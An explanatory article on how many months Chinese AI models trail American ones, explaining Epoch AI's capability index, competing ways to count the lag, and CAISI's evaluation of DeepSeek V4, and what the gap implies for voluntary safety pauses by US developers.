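# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what the gap implies for restraint by US developers

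## What does "months behind" mean, and why does it matter for AI safety?

American companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Chinese companies trail them by a gap that analysts usually state in months. If an American model reaches a certain level of capability in April and a Chinese model matches it in November, the Chinese model is seven months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025. Other estimates range from near parity to about a year.

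The number matters in debates about AI safety because an American company that holds back a dangerous model, or slows its training to make it safer, gives its rivals time to catch up. The further ahead the company is, the longer it can delay without losing its lead.

### The models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in March 2023. It scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores about 159.

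The leading American developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). xAI and Meta also build large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), but there are many others. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with "a rotating cast of dozens". Estimates of the national gap normally use the best Chinese model at each date, whichever company made it, so one company's bad year hardly changes the estimate if another does well.

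Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The big American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) explained the Chinese choice as a bid for adoption, since developers around the world take up strong models that cost them little or nothing.

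The split between Chinese and American models therefore overlaps heavily with the split between open and closed ones, and people often use one as a stand-in for the other. But Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only as a paid service, and some American companies publish weights, so an "open-weight lag" can describe an American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind.

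Nearly all these estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, that testers use to score and compare models. Once the best models get almost everything right, the scores no longer separate them, and testers have to move to harder tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compared open and closed models over several years, dealt with this by dividing the years into eras and setting the best result of each era to 100. That makes the eras roughly comparable, but a 90 in one era and a 90 in another are scores on different tests.

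OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest Epoch AI has recorded. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and promised to publish them by 27 July (Willison 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* treated the American advantage as gone. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* was more measured, saying that K3 would be the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. R1 got that close because DeepSeek switched quickly to reasoning models, whereas Moonshot scaled up methods that everyone already knew.

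### Points, months and resources

There are three common ways to state the gap, and they can point in different directions.

One way to measure the gap is by the difference in scores. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and three other American flagship models scored 53, so the gap looks very small by this measure.

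Another measure is the lag in months, which is the time between an American model reaching a level and a Chinese model matching it. Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Suppose the best American model scores 80 in January and its successors reach only 82 by December. A Chinese model that scores 80 in December is two points and 11 months behind. If the best American score had instead risen from 60 in October to 80 in December, a Chinese model that scored 60 in December would be 20 points behind but only two months behind.

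What differs between the two cases is how fast the leader was climbing. As a rule of thumb,

lag in months ≈ score gap ÷ points the leader gains per month.

The pace has changed a good deal. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A gap of seven points is worth six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. So a Chinese developer that stays exactly seven months behind will fall further behind in points as the frontier speeds up. In another Epoch AI analysis, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years covered as over the two years before.

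The rule of thumb is rough because real frontiers move in jumps. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So one company took over eight months to make a gain that corresponds, on average, to a four-month lag behind the whole field. Both numbers are right, because a lag depends on when particular companies happened to release particular models.

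The gap can also be stated in resources, such as money or computing power. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Comparing one Chinese company with four American ones exaggerates the gap, but American companies clearly spend more. For individual models, Epoch AI estimates the computing used in training. It puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, an estimate it marks as speculative, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, at 4.2 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, the American model used roughly 16 times as much computing, and it scored 5 points higher on the index (150 against 145). The gap between the same two models can therefore look wide or narrow, depending on which figure is quoted.

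Months are the natural unit for questions about restraint, because a developer that holds back loses time. One limitation is that a lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position may be quite different. In the invented example with the 20-point gap, the American side gained those points in two months, but the Chinese side might take longer.

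The other limitation is that outside testers mostly see released models. A developer may already have, and may be using, a stronger model that it has not released. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing such a model, Astra, and found signs of dangerous hacking ability.

### What developers have promised

Restraint here means that a developer or a country holds back training, release or the speed of progress for the sake of safety. Much of the discussion concerns voluntary safety frameworks, in which companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold them back if they reach set danger levels. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft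 and Amazon, but none came from a Chinese developer.

The frameworks mostly work the same way. The developer names a danger, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes severe, and tests models against it, typically during training and again before release. If a model reaches the threshold without the required safeguards in place, the developer halts its release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company commits not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework requires safeguards even during development.

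Developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed model development after a security incident involving its own models and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and because Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August.

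It is unclear how much the promises bind companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks against a list of risk-management practices. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Laws have since begun to reinforce some of these commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices fit California and European Union requirements.

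The frameworks address competition directly. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic went further, replacing its earlier policy in February 2026. That earlier policy contained a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

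Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors have strong safety measures, and notes that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Whether the first promise applies therefore depends partly on an estimate of how far behind competitors are, though the clause gives no number of months and covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

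### The China argument

People cited China as a reason against restraint before the current models existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument from Senate testimony in 2018 to the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before release. The argument has three premises and the conclusion that American developers should not hold back.

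1. The American lead over China is short. Measurement bears directly on this premise, since a lag in months is an estimate of exactly this quantity. The word "short" still needs a yardstick. A two-week pause like OpenAI's would take up about a sixth of a three-month lead, if rivals kept moving at full speed. A six-month pause would be twice as long as the whole lead.

2. Restraint uses the lead up. Measurement bears on this only in part. The lag gives a first guess at the safety margin, the time a leader can give up before the follower draws level. It does not reveal whether the follower would keep its pace if the leader slowed down. Some of the Chinese progress comes from distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a developer that holds back its strongest model also holds back those outputs. To settle this premise one would need to know why Chinese developers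 advance as fast as they do, and a series of past lags is weak evidence about that.

3. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that restraint avoids. No measurement of the gap bears on this. The premise weighs a world in which Chinese developers have the strongest AI against the chance that an American model, trained or released too early, does catastrophic harm. Its defenders often assume that whoever first builds AI with roughly human-level general ability will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a dominance that others cannot undo. If that is right, even a few months could matter enormously. If AI spreads through the economy more as electricity did, which is how Transformer describes the view of Chinese policymakers, arriving some months late costs far less. A benchmark score is the same number in both cases.

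## How does Epoch AI turn benchmark scores into months?

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of seven months from scores up to December 2025. It puts every model on one scale, the ECI, and then looks up how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. The second step requires judgement, and reasonable ways of counting the lag for a single Chinese model give anything from five months to more than eight.

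### One scale from many tests

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests, because testers move on to harder ones as models improve. Epoch AI compares them using item response theory (IRT), a method borrowed from education, where it is used to compare pupils who sat different papers. IRT estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, using the overlap in which tests the models have taken. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. B is probably more capable and would probably have scored above 90% on the easy test.

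Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the two:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract pattern puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

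| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it soon stops being useful for stronger or weaker models. WeirdML separates models less sharply but works over a wider range of ability.

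The formula also works in reverse. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, which is ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21, or about 4.5 points, above the benchmark's difficulty. One score is noisy evidence, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the scores. It allows the amount of noise to differ between benchmarks and assumes that noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 around an expected 90%. The estimates use only the scores, not release dates, training compute or the maker's nationality. They give a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch AI reports the mean and a 90% interval.

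The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. A single score means little on its own, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes about half the time. If that still held, a gap of eight points would mean tasks about three times as long.

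According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself and took results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, it relies on results reported by developers, who might cherry-pick them, but most of these benchmarks are old and hardly distinguish today's best models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that pure guessing earns zero. If testers ran a model at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI keeps the best result for each benchmark, so the ECI may reflect better performance than a typical user gets.

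Summarising a model's ability in one number is mostly reasonable, on the evidence in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Even between benchmarks of different kinds, it was 0.68. But a single number loses some information. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* experiments with four separate abilities, and cites an Epoch AI analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness" after the models that show it. A specialised model can also be very strong in its own field despite a low ECI.

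Google DeepMind, whose models are rated on the scale, funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

### The US–China rule

With every model on one scale, Epoch AI calculates the national gap as follows.

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out. Drop the first model on each list (Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B), because the data start in January 2023 and neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.
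2. For a given day, take the score of the best Chinese model so far.
3. Find the last time the leading American model scored the same or worse. Scores within one point of each other count as the same.
4. The time since then is the lag for that day. Do this for every day and take the average.

On 17 December 2025, the release date of the newest model in the data Epoch AI used, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It had 145.3 points, so an American model counts as level with it at scores up to 146.3. The leading American model was last within that limit on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. The lag on 17 December was therefore eight months.

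Over the whole period, the daily lag ranged from four months to 14 months, the time China took to surpass GPT-4. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Comparisons made on the day of such a release will therefore usually give a shorter lag than Epoch AI's daily average.

The choice of a one-point tolerance can change the estimated lag considerably. Qwen3-Max missed o3 by 1.5 points. With a slightly larger tolerance, o3 would have counted as matched, and the lag would have run from June 2025, when OpenAI released the stronger o3-pro, making it about six months instead of eight.

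The published minimum of four months doesn't quite fit the rule as written. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 when it came out on 20 January 2025. In another Epoch AI table from about the same time as the US–China estimate, OpenAI's o1-mini was the leading American model, with 136.4, until OpenAI released o1, with 142.3, on 17 December 2024. American models had passed R1's score only five weeks before R1 came out, so under that rule the minimum should be about one month. Counting from the release of o1-mini, the last American leader that R1 had overtaken, gives just over four months. Epoch AI's calculation therefore probably starts from the day the matched American model came out, rather than the day an American model passed the Chinese model's score, which makes the lags longer, sometimes by months.

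### Open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Epoch AI's lag estimates from May and October 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing Chinese models with American ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of three months and 7 points since January 2023. Its method notes give the lag as 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate in May to a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, with an interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap. The updated figures cover only the months since January 2026.

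The increase in the estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch AI had changed its calculation. In October it drew one line for open models and one for closed models, measured the horizontal distance between them at each level of capability, and averaged over the levels. In May it measured the gap day by day instead. The two averages also cover very different periods, nearly three years versus five months.

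For early 2026, the lag for open-weight models is nearly the same as the lag for Chinese models. In Epoch AI's May data, the best open models from those months include DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5), Kimi K2.5 (148.2) and Kimi K2.6 (151.6), all Chinese. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores more than five points below the weakest of them. Including Chinese models with private weights would have changed the lag little. In the December 2025 data, Alibaba's private-weight Qwen3-Max scored only 0.02 points above the company's best open model.

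Open models are a less reliable stand-in for Chinese ones further back. In the summer of 2024, the best open model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. It was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no open–closed gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The best Chinese models were still several points behind. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open models and seven for Chinese ones over almost the same years.

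The calculations also differ in how much allowance they make for error. In both open–closed estimates, an open model has caught up once the difference in scores is no longer statistically significant, which will often be easier than coming within one point. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher outright, its May estimate would have been six months instead of four. The difference between seven months for 2023–2025 and four months for 2026 therefore doesn't show that China nearly halved its lag. On the stricter count, the change is from seven months to six, and the two calculations still differ in other ways.

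### One model, several lags

The measured lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on the counting rule. K2.6 scored 151.6 in the May data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, was the first American model to pass that level, on 18 November 2025. The closest earlier American model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, has about 150.3 in Epoch AI's other tables. If the lag runs from the day American models passed its score, K2.6 was five months behind.

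But K2.6 was also the first Chinese model in the data to score higher than GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so Chinese developers took more than eight months to match it.

| How to count | Starting point | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the day American models passed K2.6's score | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| From the release of the last American leader that K2.6 beat | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
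| From the release of GPT-5 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Score gap divided by 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 points | 5.3 months |

The first three answers differ because the frontier moves in steps. American models stayed at about 150 points from August to early November 2025 and had jumped to 153.5 two weeks later. K2.6 scored between the two. The natural answer is five months if the lag means the time since American models were last at China's present level, but more than eight if it means the time China takes to reproduce a particular American model, such as GPT-5. People who quote a lag rarely say which they mean.

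The last row uses the rule of thumb from the previous section. On 20 April the leading American model in the index was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead of K2.6. At the frontier's recent average of 14 points a year, 6.1 points take 5.3 months. That happens to be close to the first row's figure, but on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months. The rule of thumb thus added nearly six weeks to K2.6's lag in three days, while measuring by calendar dates added only the three days.

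Division gives a different answer because it treats the frontier's progress as a steady climb instead of a series of steps. It estimates how long the frontier would need, at its average speed, to cover the present gap. The result depends on the leader's recent releases, while the calendar count depends on what the leader had released by autumn 2025. A third method is to find when the fitted trend line reached the Chinese score. Epoch AI fitted such a line to the American models that led on release, using data from 1 September 2026. The line reached K2.6's score, by then re-estimated at 151.0, at the end of August 2025, which makes the lag 7.6 months. This is longer than the calendar count of five months because American models were two to four points below the line in October and November 2025, so they reached K2.6's level later than the trend suggests.

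### How much is statistical error?

K2.6's score is an estimate, and in May 2026 its 90% interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3. With a score at the bottom of that range, K2.6 would have trailed GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months however it is counted. With a score at the top, K2.6 would have led every American model then in the index for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

Reading the interval this way exaggerates the uncertainty, because much of the error is shared across models. GPT-5 has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6 in the same data, even though Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. This suggests that the uncertainty is largely about how far the top of the scale stretches. If it stretches further, K2.6 and its American rivals all move up together, and their order may not change.

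Epoch AI's May estimate deals with this by bootstrapping, which gauges error by resampling the data. Epoch AI draws a new set of scores at random from the real ones, so that some appear twice and others drop out, and then refits the whole index. It repeats this many times and compares the open model with each past leader within the same refit, so that any stretching or shrinking of the scale affects both. If the open model scores higher than a past leader in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up with that leader.

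This is a generous standard, since a model can lose the comparison in 19 refits out of 20 and still count as level. It also favours models with little data. Qwen3-Max had 144.9 points in May, with an interval from 139.8 to 159.4. A model with such uncertain results is more likely to win one refit in 20 than a thoroughly tested model with the same score. The four-month estimate therefore reflects when open models could plausibly have caught up. The six-month estimate, which requires the higher score, is closer to a best guess and seems better to quote for most purposes.

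By September, more data had narrowed Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 to between 149.4 and 152.6. If the American scores stay fixed, the bottom of this range puts K2.6 just below GPT-5, a gap of 8.4 months, and the top puts it just below Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of five months. Even the narrower interval is therefore consistent with both estimates of the gap.

The central estimates had also moved, because each new result can shift the scores of every model in the fit. K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro in the May estimates and 7.6 points behind in September's. At 14 points a year, this raised the estimated lag on the day of K2.6's release from 5.3 months to 6.5, though neither model had changed. Differences of about a month between published estimates therefore hardly need explaining.

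Epoch AI names two sources of error that would make its estimates of the gap too short, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix either. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. US government testers ran their own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind. In October 2025, however, Epoch AI had too few results to score some of the newest open models, so the gap probably looked larger than it was.

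The lag on a general index can also differ from the lag in the abilities that matter most for safety. The ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, for instance, although several developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

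## Why did US government testers place DeepSeek V4 further behind than its developer did?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April 2026. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the best American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, put V4 about eight months behind. Most of the difference comes from three tests that DeepSeek didn't report: a hacking test, a private programming test and a set of abstract puzzles. On the other six tests CAISI used, V4 was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old.

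### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation on 1 May. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
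| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | – |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| **Overall** | **Points** | **800** | **999** | **1260** | **749** |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking exercises. In PortBench, the model gets a command-line tool written in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as held-out tests, meaning developers should not have been able to train on the questions.

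V4 trailed mostly on three of the nine tests. On CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six, it averaged 88%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for GPT-5.5.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI combines the results with a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI uses. It treats every task as a separate exam question:

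chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The formula is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Unlike Epoch AI's formula, it has no separate slope for each benchmark.

Without slopes, a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high.

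On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. If V4's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 61%, and if V4's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, which gives it about three times V4's odds of success.

These ratios apply to single tasks, and the ratios between the average scores in the table are much smaller. On the cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%, which is about a fivefold difference in odds. No other test shows a larger ratio except OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. Averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. Suppose V4 solves half of a test's tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. If GPT-5.5's odds of success are fourteen times as high on every task, V4 averages 50% and GPT-5.5 averages 80%, which is only a fourfold difference in odds.

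CAISI's weighting gives the three difficult tests, CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, a lot of influence. It weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so if only the nine tests in the table count, the three difficult tests carry half the weight, instead of the third they would carry if all nine were weighted equally.

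Their real influence is probably even greater, because under CAISI's formula, the evidence a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time but only 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. The mathematics tests, on which all four models score at least 90%, therefore hardly affect the result, and the size of the gap depends on a few benchmarks.

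CAISI gives V4's score a 95% margin of error of 28 points either way. It found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If GPT-5 would score about 800, as V4 did, American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. At that pace, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The margin covers chance variation on these tests, but not how the score might change with different tests.

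### What DeepSeek reported

CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less. It reported that on standard reasoning tests V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It based its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag on those results. On agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, DeepSeek's internal tests placed V4 close to Opus 4.5. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), judged DeepSeek's own figure broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

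The disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's three to six months and CAISI's eight, and part of it depends on where the count starts. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5, the starting point that gave Kimi K2.6 its longest lag. On Epoch AI's index, American models barely improved for three months after that release. If the same was true on CAISI's scale, counting from the end of that plateau could shorten V4's lag by up to three months.

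DeepSeek also places V4 above GPT-5.2, while CAISI places it near GPT-5. DeepSeek's table has no hacking test and no ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek did not have access to PortBench. The table includes several tests on which V4 leads, such as competitive programming, where V4 had a rating of 3206 against 3168 for GPT-5.4. But even DeepSeek's table shows V4 well behind on some tests. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4 scored 38%, GPT-5.4 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%.

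### Test conditions, tuning or real weakness?

DeepSeek and CAISI both ran SWE-Bench Verified, and their results show how much test conditions matter. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, a gap of 0.2 points. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, a gap of five points. V4 scored about seven points lower in CAISI's setup than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower.

The setups differed mainly in the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and in how much text the model could process. DeepSeek used its own scaffold and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Text the model writes counts in full towards this budget, while text it reads counts for much less. This budget could lower V4's score, because its strongest mode reasons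 at great length. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 scored 73.6% with reasoning switched off, the same score CAISI measured with reasoning at its maximum.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticise this kind of setup. Developers train their models to work in richer scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so they argue that a fair comparison would use each model's preferred scaffold and prompts. They say simple setups make models look unable to port software, and cite the port of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from one language to another, which changed a million lines of code. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench in CAISI's simple setup, so porting was possible there. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

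A five-point scaffold effect like the one on SWE-Bench would explain only part of the gaps on the three difficult tests. On PortBench, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points and GPT-5.5 by 34. The scaffold could matter more on PortBench because the tasks are longer, but it doesn't help explain V4's 17-point gap behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI doesn't list among its agentic tests.

Tuning to public benchmarks would fit this pattern. A developer can train a model on questions similar to those in well-known tests, which raises its scores on those tests more than its ability on other tasks. The two software tests seem to show this effect. V4 scores 74% on the public one and 44% on the private one, a drop of 30 points, while GPT-5.5 drops by only three points.

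GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, complicates that explanation because its score drops slightly more than V4's, from 73% to 41%. It also matches V4's scores on the cyber test and FrontierScience. So a drop of this size is not unique to Chinese models. PortBench may simply be harder, in which case any weaker model would do badly on it. Perhaps OpenAI also tuned its small model to public tests, but the drop alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

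The tuning explanation also fits the cyber test poorly, because the test's exercises are public. The gap there looks more like a real weakness in agentic hacking, which CAISI had also found in September 2025, when it compared three earlier DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

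Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The weakness thus appears on several tests and in models from two Chinese developers. DeepSeek concedes that open models still trail closed ones on agentic coding.

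V4's real weakness on long or unfamiliar tasks therefore seems the best explanation for most of the gap, and CAISI's setup probably widened it a little. Tuning may well have helped V4 on the public tests, but these results don't show how much.

### How far to trust the tester

Brand and Lambert point out a problem with each of the three tests that account for the difference. CAISI ran V4 on only a subset of the cyber exercises and used its statistical model to estimate the full score. For ARC-AGI-2, it averaged scores over tasks differently from the official leaderboard. This doesn't distort the comparison within CAISI's table, but it prevents a direct check against published results.

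PortBench is the hardest test to check because outsiders can't see its tasks, so they can't look for errors or rerun it. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, since the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 on PortBench is almost six times its standard error.

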